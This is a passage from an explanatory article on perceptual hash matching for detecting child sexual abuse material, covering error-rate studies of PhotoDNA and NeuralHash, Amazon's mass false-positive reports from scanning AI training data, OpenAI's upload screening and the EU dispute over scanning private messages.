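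Requiring many matches was a sensible way to cope with an imperfect hash, because a single false match would not expose anyone's account. On this basis, Apple claimed it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year.

The main objection was about the list, so better matching would not have answered it. The system could search for any picture whose hash somebody had added, such as a protest poster, and users would have no way to check what was on the list. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among those concerned that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. Apple published a more detailed account of its safeguards about a week after the announcement, but it eventually withdrew the proposal. According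 to Hawkes and colleagues, Apple explained in August 2023 that it could not have built the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it is for. Although Apple's plan to scan on devices ended, both the UK and the European Union have proposed such scanning as a way to check messages before they are encrypted.

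### Building and sharing the lists

Child-protection organisations build their lists from images that their own analysts or the police have identified. NCMEC, for example, computes PhotoDNA signatures for known images and shares them with online services, as ICMEC's *PhotoDNA* describes. The IWF maintains its own list in Britain, and specialist investigators in 68 countries could use Interpol's database by 2022. Companies can also exchange hashes through the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*.

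Ofcom describes a common arrangement in which many organisations may search a shared list but only a few especially trusted ones may change it. Members get access under contract. This protects the list from tampering, but a small company may have trouble getting access, and any mistake in the list affects everyone who relies on it. The lists have grown quickly. NCMEC's held just over 5 million hashes in 2021, and it was sharing more than twice as many at the end of 2025.

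Moving a list to a new hash function is difficult because the operator needs the original images. A PhotoDNA hash can't be compared with a PDQ hash, and neither can be calculated from the other. Most companies can't lawfully keep the images, and an operator without them would have to start again and could lose years of work. This helps explain why PhotoDNA, a function from 2009, is still so widely used. Steinebach's shorter version of PhotoDNA doesn't need the images because it uses the existing hashes, but it still depends on PhotoDNA.

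Services for victims of intimate-image abuse build their lists from hashes that victims submit. Take It Down, which NCMEC runs, is for people who were under 18 when the picture was taken. StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline launched in December 2021, is for adults. In both cases, the victim selects an image on their own phone or computer, software there computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. The service passes it to participating platforms, which look for matching uploads. Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023.

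This lets victims act before an image has appeared anywhere, which matters when someone is threatening to publish it, and they don't have to show it to a stranger. But because nobody at the service has seen the picture, the hash is unverified when it reaches the platforms. Victims also rely on the hash not to reveal too much about the picture, so the reconstruction studies are most relevant to them.

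The choice of hash affects what these services can find. In 2022, StopNCII used PDQ for images but MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos, so a platform could find a resized photograph but not a video re-saved at lower quality. In 2024, Microsoft gave StopNCII a version of PhotoDNA that runs on the victim's device, and began testing the resulting hashes in Bing search. Microsoft has since extended StopNCII matching to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox, according to its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. Microsoft says it uses "validated" hashes. StopNCII never receives the pictures, so these are presumably hashes that a reviewer has confirmed after a match.

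## How reliably PhotoDNA and other image hashes match

PhotoDNA's 2008 design targets allowed at most one wrongly flagged image in 50 billion and a miss rate of no more than 1%. Well over a hundred organisations now use the program, but nobody has published evidence that it meets the false-positive target, and published tests give conflicting results on whether it meets the miss-rate target.

### The 1 in 50 billion figure

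PhotoDNA's reported error rate of about 1 in 50 billion began as a requirement and was later presented as a result. Farid (2019) gave it as the "expected error rate" in written testimony to the US Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, without describing any test or calculation behind it. The European Commission repeated the figure in 2023 and said it was "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to Farid's testimony and found no independent study that confirmed it.

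Other claims are just as hard to check. Steinebach cites an NCMEC study that put the false positive rate below 1 in a trillion, but suspects that this figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists "non-negligible inaccuracy" among the limits of perceptual hashing.

It is unclear whether the 1 in 50 billion figure is a rate per image or per comparison between two images. The 2008 requirement was about images, so a system that checked 50 billion harmless pictures could flag one of them. But when Farid explained PhotoDNA to Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, he used the number to describe how distinct one image's hash is from another's, which sounds like a rate per comparison.

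The difference is large because a service compares each upload with every entry on its list. If one comparison in 50 billion gives a false match, a service with a list of 10 million entries will wrongly match about one harmless upload in 5,000. PhotoDNA could therefore fit Farid's description and still have an error rate 10 million times the 2008 target.

### A test on 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven, looked for errors that occur without tampering. They computed PhotoDNA and NeuralHash hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and checked the roughly 20 billion possible pairs for matches.

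The researchers counted a match as a false collision if the two pictures looked different, and treated unclear cases as correct matches. They identified at least 4,629 duplicates or close lookalikes in the collection and counted how many the hash functions failed to match.

Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's threshold secret, so they tried L2 distances of 150 and 175, the two ends of the range Steinebach suggested. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes as matches. The last two columns of the table extend the results to larger collections, using a calculation explained below.

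| Function and matching rule | False collisions | Similar images missed | Effective length in bits | Chance that a face image falsely matches a list of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 24.1% | 34.2 | 0.05% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 17.8% | 29.2 | 1.6% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | 64.7% | 30.7 | 0.55% |

Raising PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 recovered about a quarter of the missed images but produced 32 times as many false collisions. At both thresholds, the miss rate was far above the 1% that the 2008 target allows.

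NeuralHash's first false collision appeared after about 70,000 hashes. If its 96 bits were independent and evenly balanced, the first would be expected after about 280 trillion. NeuralHash did worse on blurred photographs, which the researchers tested because abusers may blur faces to hide their identity. Heavily blurred photographs produced 270 false collisions, and when only the face was blurred, NeuralHash missed 77.3% of the similar images. Apple updated NeuralHash around the end of 2023, but the new version again gave 12 false collisions on sharp faces and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

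Neither function produced any false collisions on pictures without people. False collisions therefore depend at least partly on what a picture shows, which fits the earlier finding that NeuralHash bits are uneven for faces.

### What counts as a miss

The miss rates are harder to interpret than the false collisions. Some of the "similar" images were exact duplicates or filtered versions of the same photograph, but others were separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. A program designed to find copies of known images doesn't have to match separate photographs, so some of the 24.1% are arguably not errors. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give one rate for all the similar images, so readers can't tell how many true copies PhotoDNA missed.

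The researchers' 64.7% figure for NeuralHash is a fair measure of exact matching on similar images, but it probably overstates what Apple's full system would have missed. Apple's published design indicates that the system would also have accepted some hashes that were close but not identical, which would have caught more of the similar images. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that it would also have added false positives.

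Steinebach first tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, whose similar poses make false matches more likely, and compared each photograph with compressed and resized copies of itself. PhotoDNA matched about 98.7% of these copies at a threshold of 150 and 99.6% at 175, and heavier compression made almost no difference. PhotoDNA therefore meets or comes very close to the 99% target for the changes that messaging apps and websites make every day.

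PhotoDNA did much worse on cropped copies. A threshold loose enough to catch them reliably would also produce many false matches. Steinebach found other weaknesses in how PhotoDNA handles changes to a picture's geometry. In June 2023, Microsoft said an update had addressed some of these.

Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 1,000 photographs, using four ordinary kinds of edit. All three handled compression well but did badly on two of the other edits. Resizing changed at least a tenth of the bits in PDQ's hash for 27% of the photographs, but never as much as a fifth. NeuralHash was the most robust overall, even though it had the worst miss rate in the Leuven study. The two studies used different pictures and different rules for a match, so their results don't directly conflict.

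Most of the gap between Steinebach's 1% and the Leuven study's 24% probably comes from images that differ by more than compression or resizing. Which figure is closer to a real service's miss rate depends on how people alter abusive images before uploading them, which neither study measured.

A missed image also matters less for finding offenders than for removing pictures. Farid told Fairbrother that people who trade this material tend to have hundreds or thousands of images, and that one match can lead to a warrant to search the rest. If someone uploads five listed images and PhotoDNA has an independent 24.1% chance of missing each one, it will miss all five less than once in a thousand times. The misses won't be fully independent, since the same person may have altered every file in the same way. For removal, every miss matters, because catching one picture doesn't help the child in another.

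### Why a smaller test found no false matches

Steinebach found no false matches at thresholds of 150 and 175. The Leuven researchers say their results contradict this, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the tests.

The 2,000 cheerleader photographs form about 2 million pairs. In a second test, Steinebach compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a collection of 160,000, about 96 million comparisons in all. The closest pair was a correct match between colour and black-and-white versions of one photograph. The next closest pair, at a distance of 221, seemed to come from a series taken within a short time.

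The Leuven study found one false collision in about 20 billion pairs at a threshold of 150. At that rate, a test with 96 million comparisons would have had roughly a 1 in 200 chance of finding one. Steinebach described these experiments as minimal compared with practical use, and warned that a service checking billions of images might need a stricter threshold.

### From pairs of images to millions of uploads

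To estimate what would happen at a larger scale, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce as many false collisions as they saw. In an ideal hash every bit is an independent, fair coin toss. Two unrelated images then match with probability

*p* = 2^(−*n*′)

where *n*′ is the number of bits. After setting aside the duplicates and lookalikes, the researchers had 197,970 images, or about 19.6 billion pairs. One false collision gives a *p* of about 1 in 19.6 billion, and an *n*′ of 34.2. This is the *effective length* in the table. At threshold 150, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits tell faces apart about as well as 34 ideal bits would.

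The chance that a harmless upload falsely matches at least one of *L* entries on a list is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, or roughly *L* × *p* when the result is small.

With a list of 10 million entries, the chance that a face photograph falsely matches one of them is 10 million divided by 19.6 billion, or about 0.05%. A service would get about 500 false matches for every million face photographs that users upload. At threshold 175, it would get about 16,000. NCMEC's shared list has slightly more than 10 million entries.

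Whether 500 false matches is a lot depends on how many real matches there are. If 100 of the million uploads are copies of listed images and PhotoDNA catches 76 of them, the service will flag about 576 uploads, and about 13% of those flags will be correct. Reviewers could check that many. But a service that closed accounts without review would mostly close innocent people's accounts.

This estimate is rough, partly because the result at threshold 150 depends on a single collision. If the true rate were 1 in 50 billion pairs, a study of this size would still find at least one false collision about a third of the time, so the study doesn't refute Farid's figure if that figure refers to comparisons. If it refers to images, as the 2008 requirement did, the estimated rate is about 25 million times too high. At threshold 175, the figure doesn't hold on either reading, since 32 collisions amount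 to about 1 in 600 million pairs.

The estimate also assumes that the uploads and the list both consist of celebrity portraits. These are mostly frontal shots with little variety, and more than 70% show white people. Real photographs vary much more, which should make false matches rarer. The researchers could not test this on CSAM. They had asked organisations that hold such material for help, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

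Finding no false matches in 20 billion pairs of pictures without people is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7 billion. At that rate, checking uploads against a list of 10 million entries would produce about 1,500 false matches per million uploads, so the result doesn't show that false matches among such pictures would be negligible on a large service.

Reporting figures suggest that the estimate for faces is too high for ordinary use. In 2019 Farid put uploads to Facebook at about a billion a day. At 500 false matches per million, that would produce half a million false matches a day, or over 180 million a year. All companies together reported 29.4 million images to NCMEC in 2025. Many uploads don't show faces, and reviewers may discard false matches before anyone reports them. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary photographs collide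 less often than celebrity portraits, or that services use stricter thresholds than 150. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel think the thresholds in use keep false positives manageable but lead to more misses and require a lot of human checking.

The Leuven researchers also cite the 0.12% false positive rate that Meta reported for 2024, after appeals, as consistent with their own estimates. The comparison is weak because a rate based on appeals presumably describes content that Meta had already flagged, while the Leuven estimates describe all the images a service checks. Meta's rate also leaves out wrongly flagged users who never appealed.

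The same arithmetic raises doubts about Apple's abandoned plan to flag accounts only after around 30 matches. NCMEC's list had about 5 million hashes in 2021. With NeuralHash's effective length of 30.7 bits, a face photograph would falsely match one of them about 0.3% of the time, so someone with 10,000 such photographs could expect roughly 30 false matches. Family photographs are more varied than celebrity portraits, and Apple's staff would have reviewed the matches before reporting anyone. But it's hard to see how Apple could have been confident that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year.

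### Deliberate evasion

The errors described so far were accidental. Researchers disagree widely about how well the hashes withstand deliberate evasion, largely because they gave the attacker different knowledge and set different limits.

Madden and colleagues tested black-box attackers who could read the hash of any image they submitted. They limited attackers to about 5,000 attempts per image and restricted how much the altered picture could differ from the original. An attack succeeded only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits. On 100 photographs, the most successful attack on each hash function had a success rate of 1% for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA.

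They also tried to give an image a hash close to that of a chosen, different image. An attacker could use this to make an innocent picture match the list. No attempt brought the two hashes within 10% of each other.

Madden and colleagues concluded that the three functions show "notable robustness", and criticised earlier research for leaving out realistic limits. For example, one earlier attack on PDQ succeeded 73% of the time but needed up to 8 million queries, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

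The conclusion is reasonable for PDQ within those limits, but it doesn't fit the 92% for PhotoDNA. However, that 92% may include altered images that a real PhotoDNA matcher would still catch, because the researchers compared PhotoDNA's hashes by Hamming distance, which can exaggerate small changes in them. In their test of ordinary edits, resizing changed at least 10% of the hash's bits for 99% of the photographs, but Steinebach matched about 99% of resized copies using the L2 distance.

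Madden and colleagues required a 30% change because McKeown and Buchanan (2023) had found that most pairs of distinct images differ by more than that. But to avoid detection, an altered image only has to fall outside the service's own threshold, and the 30-bit limit set by PDQ's developers is about 12%. When Madden and colleagues counted any change of at least 10% as a success, the best attacks worked 64% of the time against PDQ and 99% against NeuralHash. PDQ's robustness depends on a fairly loose threshold, which brings more false matches.

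One proposed defence is to randomly flip some of the bits in each hash, so that an attacker learns less from each attempt. This cut the attackers' best result against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27% under the 30% rule, but left it at 100% under the 10% rule. Random flips would also move the hashes of real copies away from the entries on the list, so a service would need to measure how many correct matches it would lose.

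Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, report success rates at or near 100% for attackers who know how PhotoDNA works.

The attacker's knowledge of the hash function helps explain the contrast with Madden and colleagues' verdict. Someone who knows the function can calculate how a change to the picture will affect the hash, while a black-box attacker has to work this out by trial and error and may run out of attempts. An ordinary user of an online service has even less information than Madden and colleagues' attackers, who saw the full hash each time. Someone uploading a picture usually learns at most whether the service accepted it.

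Any picture will stop matching if someone damages it enough, so an attack's success rate also means little without a limit on how much damage is allowed. Madden and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the picture changed too much, even if the hash no longer matched. Two studies with different limits can therefore report very different success rates against the same hash function.

The white-box result suggests that determined, technically skilled opponents are a risk to services that use PhotoDNA. Outside researchers have produced a mathematical description of a function with the same outputs, so Microsoft can't rely on secrecy to limit such people to black-box attacks. The result is much less relevant to the many people who pass on known images without altering them.

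### Responses from Apple, Microsoft and the IWF

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to Apple and Microsoft before publication. They say that Apple reproduced all the results, acknowledged the problems and was looking into solutions, and that discussions with Microsoft were constructive and focused on fixing the shortcomings. They confirm that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use, but add that PhotoDNA is continually updated, including to reduce false positives and improve appeals. Neither company's reported response includes a competing error rate, and Microsoft's doesn't include the threshold others would need to calculate one.

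In June, the IWF's chief technology officer rejected the idea that hash matching is immature or unreliable (Sexton, 2026, *Separating fact from fiction*). Sexton compared a full detection system to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but several different slices together cover most of them. The layers include known-image matching, tools for finding new material and signs of grooming, reporting systems and human review. Sexton also called for strong redress when a match is wrong, and for companies to be open about how their systems work.

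Combining PhotoDNA with other layers helps with missed matches, since a classifier or a user's report may catch a copy that PhotoDNA overlooks. It helps less with false positives, because each additional detector can produce more of them. Only layers that check a match before anyone acts on it, such as human review, reduce false positives. Human review also intrudes on privacy, since a stranger has to look at the innocent person's photograph.

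Sexton's article gives no error rates. It describes a hash match as knowing that the content shows a child being abused. That is close to true for a cryptographic hash on an accurate list, but the Leuven study found cases where it is false for a perceptual hash. Farid told Congress that more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports NCMEC received in 2018 came from PhotoDNA. This shows that PhotoDNA finds a great deal of abusive material, but it doesn't show how much it misses.

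The dispute has since become part of the debate over the EU's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics fear could lead to the scanning of private messages. According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), 594 researchers had signed an open letter against the scanning proposals by 1 December. The letter describes detection by perceptual hash as "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". That criticism is fair when applied to the 1 in 50 billion figure, at least if the figure refers to images.

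The letter also warns that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's data. That is far above the 0.05% estimated for PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, but not so far above the 1.6% estimated at 175. The argument therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which only Microsoft and the services that use PhotoDNA know. Organisations such as NCMEC and the IWF could resolve much of the remaining doubt by running the Leuven test on the material they hold, which outside researchers can't lawfully collect.

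## Hash lists in use at AI companies

Companies that use hash lists seldom publish how many of their matches were wrong. Amazon did in 2026, after reporting more than a million files from its AI training data as suspected CSAM and then finding that almost none of them were CSAM.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans data from the public web for known CSAM before using it to train its foundation models. Amazon describes the amount it scanned in 2025 only as "billions of pieces" of content. The scan flagged 1,098,047 items, all of which Amazon removed from the training data and reported to NCMEC through an account it had created for AI projects.

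NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI. The form's documentation said the box marked files believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for known images in training data, prompts that asked for CSAM and attempts to upload known images. Most people who heard about these reports in 2025 thought they concerned AI-generated images. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and described them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of them came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn describes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* how the misunderstanding lasted for half a year and was repeated in a press release for a Senate bill.

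In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. They were matches against a database of known CSAM, so at least 78% of the "AI-related" reports had involved no generated images. The article also quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company used "an over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. The reports therefore don't show that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of known abuse images on the public web, although Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, interpreted the news that way in a letter to NCMEC the same day. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

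Amazon (2026) disclosed the actual percentage in April, when Senator Charles Grassley asked about the reports. It said human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the items as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon had retracted those reports. It said extra filters had since substantially reduced the false-positive rate, but it did not give the new rate.

Amazon filed 1,120,171 reports in 2025 across all its services, but only 26,500 remained after the retractions. Most of the remaining reports came from Amazon Photos, its picture-storage service, which reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. Amazon Photos also uses Thorn's software for hash matching, but human reviewers verify the matches.

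### Why almost every match was wrong

A matcher's precision depends on three quantities. The *base rate*, *π*, is the share of scanned items that really are CSAM. The detection rate, *r*, is the share of those that the matcher flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of all other items that it flags. For each item scanned, the matcher produces on average *rπ* correct matches and *f*(1 − *π*) false ones, so

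precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Amazon has not published an exact count of the items it scanned. Assuming it scanned 2 billion, the matcher wrongly flagged 1,093,671 of them, or about 0.055%, and correctly passed more than 99.9% of the material that wasn't CSAM. Its precision was only 0.4%, because it made 2.2 correct matches per million items and 547 false ones.

The precision is the confirmed items divided by the flagged ones, so it doesn't depend on the assumed total. If Amazon scanned 5 billion items, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.022%, but the precision would still be 0.4%. Because the false-positive rate depends on the assumed total, the similarity between 0.055% and the Leuven estimate for PhotoDNA on photographs of faces doesn't mean much. Amazon has not said which hash function it used.

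Amazon's figures don't show the detection rate either, because its reviewers looked only at what the matcher had flagged. If the matcher caught 90% of the CSAM, the 2 billion items contained about 4,860 such images, and the matcher missed nearly 500 of them. If it caught half, it missed as many as it found. The missed images would have stayed in the training data unless some other filter removed them.

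With a 90% detection rate, a flagged item was about 1,600 times as likely to be CSAM as an item picked at random. But a random item had only about a 1 in 400,000 chance of being CSAM, so a flagged item had only about a 1 in 250 chance.

A much larger share of the same matcher's flags would be correct where CSAM is more common. The next table shows the results at different base rates, with the detection rate still at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.055%.

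| CSAM per million items scanned | Correct matches per million | False matches per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (Amazon's data, on these assumptions) | 2.2 | 547 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 547 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 546 | 62% |

A matcher that works well on one service therefore may not work well on another, and a company can't judge a matcher by its false-positive rate alone. The false-positive rate would have to be about 250 times lower for even half of Amazon's matches to be correct at the same detection rate.

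Amazon's loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning training data. Discarding an extra 547 items per million does a model almost no harm, whereas an abusive image left in the data may help it produce more such images. A loose threshold is less suitable for reporting, because somebody has to deal with each report. Amazon seems to have used the same threshold for both. It could have deleted everything the loose threshold flagged and reported only very close matches or matches a reviewer had confirmed.

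According to the Bloomberg article, Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing something. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM that they know about, so erring on the side of reporting is understandable. But an unreviewed match with a 1 in 250 chance of being right is weak grounds for a report.

### What false reports cost

Amazon's AI account filed an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that these reports did not include the file, its hash, or any information about where Amazon had found it. NCMEC's staff therefore could not check the matches or pick out the few that were real.

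The false reports probably wasted less of investigators' time because they contained so little to investigate. But the same batch included 4,376 genuine items that were on the public web, and NCMEC could not use the reports to get them taken down until Amazon supplied the addresses. Because of the million false reports, the children pictured had to wait longer for the images to be removed.

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained the reports in a few sentences when it began sending them, and NCMEC could have asked why an account was suddenly filing 25 times as many reports as before. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its reporting system to allow clearer reports, but that companies would still decide how much to put in them. That is a fair point about the hashes missing from Amazon's reports, but it doesn't excuse the checkbox. NCMEC had designed it and had known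 for about a year that companies were using it in different ways.

The error also distorted public debate, because newspapers and senators took the 380,000 reports to be about AI-generated abuse. If the 0.4% precision held all year, those reports included only about 1,500 real abuse images, none of them AI-generated.

No customer was accused in Amazon's case, because the company was scanning web pages, not customers' files. On a service with user accounts, the same mistake can put a named person under suspicion of a serious crime. OpenAI says that its reports may contain information about the user, and that NCMEC reviews reports and sends them to the police. A company can retract a false report, but the police may already have carried out a search by then.

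Human review before reporting would have prevented nearly all of this. At ten seconds an item, one person could have checked the 1,098,047 items in about 3,050 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Amazon could easily afford that, but the work is distressing, and companies have to look after the people who do it. Reviewers also make mistakes. Someone who sees 250 harmless pictures for every abusive one may stop paying attention, and it can be hard to tell whether a person is 17 or 19 from a picture.

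Review can't recover images the matcher missed, and it works best before the report goes out. Amazon's reviewers eventually corrected the record, but the false figures had already circulated for months.

### How OpenAI screens uploads

OpenAI checks what users upload to ChatGPT against hash lists and with Thorn's classifier, and it can trace a match to a particular account. If either method detects possible CSAM, OpenAI can stop the model from complying with the user's request. It screens prompts separately.

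After reporting a user to NCMEC and banning them, OpenAI investigates further if there are signs that a child is still being abused, and sends NCMEC a supplemental report so that the case can get priority. Other investigators look for banned users who have opened new accounts. When the upload comes through another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI notifies the developer and expects them to ban the user. It bans developers who don't deal with a persistent problem.

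OpenAI has experts review content after a classifier flags it, but its description of the system doesn't make clear whether anyone also reviews every hash match before the company reports it. Amazon's experience suggests that someone should, unless the matching threshold is very strict.

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content. These numbers are larger than the number of offenders or of different images, since several reports can concern one user and the same file can count more than once. OpenAI reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads. The totals don't separate hash-list matches from classifier detections or count mistakes, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from them.

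Such a system is also hard to test. OpenAI points out that US law prohibits creating or possessing CSAM, even to test a model's safeguards. The company wants legal protection for companies that do this work responsibly. The British government has moved to let authorised bodies do such testing, and the IWF hopes to be one of them.

### Generated images that are on no list

New photographs of abuse are also missing from hash lists at first. But someone has to abuse a child to take one, whereas a person with an unsafe image generator can keep making new pictures indefinitely, and adding one of them to a list does nothing to stop the next.

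Hash lists can also miss new images of victims whose earlier images are already listed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes 202 models for making abusive images that its analysts found on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Offenders had trained some of these models to produce likenesses of identified victims. The analysts have also seen offenders use AI to sharpen or rework old abuse images. A perceptual hash may still match a sharpened copy, because the layout is the same, but it probably won't match a reworked scene.

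In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. It put 65% of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-generated images.

The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is an increase of more than 26,000%, but any large rise from such a small starting number produces an enormous percentage. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the IWF handles. The 8,029 items equal about 2.5% of the 317,101 images and videos it added to its hash list that year. The figures also depend on where analysts look and what they recognise. IWF staff can sometimes tell that a picture is synthetic only because they know the child in it and know the event never happened, so they may have counted some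 generated images as photographs.

Even so, the IWF's figures are better evidence of growth than the NCMEC reports that made headlines in 2025. IWF analysts looked at each item, while most of the NCMEC reports were automated matches from Amazon's training data. Pfefferkorn concluded after the Bloomberg article that companies were reporting very little AI-generated CSAM, and called this good news. The amount that companies report may be small even while the amount that analysts find is growing fast.

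A separate NCMEC list of AI-generated CSAM can help companies block images that people share repeatedly and keep them out of training data. NCMEC would also know from a match that a reviewer had already judged the image to be synthetic. That could save investigators from searching for a child who doesn't exist, though they would still need to check whether the image was based on a real child.

If a picture didn't match anything on a list of synthetic images, that wouldn't show it was a real photograph, and each entry is only as reliable as the decision that the image was synthetic. The number of entries would also be a poor measure of how much material exists, because the list would leave out anything that hasn't been found.

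### The EU dispute over known and new material

In the European Union, the difference between known and new material has become the subject of a legal dispute about private messages. EU law protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 the rules have covered webmail and messaging apps as well as traditional telephone services. A temporary law from 2021 made an exception that let providers scan for child sexual abuse. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan messages voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

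These rules probably don't cover chatbot uploads, since they concern messages between people, and they don't apply to scans of training data from the public web. They matter to AI companies mainly because people also share generated images in private messages. A rule that allowed matching only against known material would leave most new generated images there undetected.

**How the first law lapsed.** The temporary law was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed a two-year extension, which the Council of the EU, representing the member states' governments, supported without changes. Talks with the European Parliament failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Unknown material was one of the points at issue. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns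 against the scanning, wrote that the Parliament had rejected automated assessment of such material by a single vote. An update to Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) quotes him.

The Parliament confirmed the expiry in a final vote on 26 March. That day the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. This forecast was made before the law lapsed, so it doesn't show how many cases the police lost.

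The gap between the interim laws lasted more than three months. The Parliament approved a replacement on 9 July with amendments that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, and the new law applies until 3 April 2028, as CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) explains. The new law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

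The regulation allows scanning for both known and new material but sets a stricter condition for new material. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), a person must confirm previously unidentified material before the provider reports it. For known material, a positive hit is a match with a database of verified CSAM, and the text requires human intervention only "where necessary". Providers may also make hashes of material they have reliably identified as abusive, so a confirmed new image can become a known one.

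It is reasonable to trust hash matches more than classifiers if the matcher is strict. But a perceptual hash can wrongly match a family photograph. That photograph is previously unidentified material, and the provider won't know this unless somebody looks at it. A provider with a threshold as loose as Amazon's could therefore send false reports without the human check that the law requires for such material.

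The law requires the technology to keep errors as low as possible but sets no maximum rate. Users can complain to the provider or go to court if the provider wrongly reports them or blocks their account. Providers must also publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the start date for this requirement. If companies count their errors carefully, these reports could supply some of the evidence from working systems that is missing from the argument about PhotoDNA.

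The European Commission proposed permanent rules on detecting child sexual abuse material in May 2022, and the three EU institutions have been negotiating over them since December 2025. A diplomatic cable from Germany's representation in Brussels, dated 18 November, shows that they still disagree about what providers may search for. At least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming, meaning adults' attempts to approach children for sexual abuse. Several others would allow searches for known and new material, and some only for known material, according to anoni.net's summary of the cable. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament insists on limiting searches to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval.

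The base-rate arithmetic partly supports the Parliament's position. Abusive images should be much more common among people the police already suspect than among all users, so a larger share of matches will be correct. Far fewer innocent people would also have their messages scanned. Searching everyone's messages for new material combines a very low base rate with a detector that has to classify previously unseen images.

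A drawback of targeted searches is that they need a suspect. In Farid's account of PhotoDNA, a match against a known image often gives the police their first reason to investigate someone. If companies could search only the accounts of existing suspects, the police would lose many of those leads. Searching only for known material would also miss almost every newly generated image, as well as photographs of ongoing abuse, which are arguably the most urgent to find.

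Supporters of wider scanning add that the present rules leave too much undetected. In the cable, Spain's representative mentions more than 1,000 child sexual abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok, and the Commission's representative says some providers don't search on a large scale because of legal uncertainty. It isn't clear that wider scanning of private messages would have caught the TikTok videos. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, told Rudl that any law permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would not survive in court.

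The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But according to Reuter, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on a user's own device before messages are encrypted, much as Apple once planned.

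Ambassadors from the member states discussed the proposal on 2 December. The same day, the IWF urged the Irish government to reach an agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). There was still no deal by 5 December, and the next talks are due on 8 December. If they fail, providers can continue to scan unencrypted messages for known and new material under the interim law until 3 April 2028.

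## Blocklists and filters for prompts

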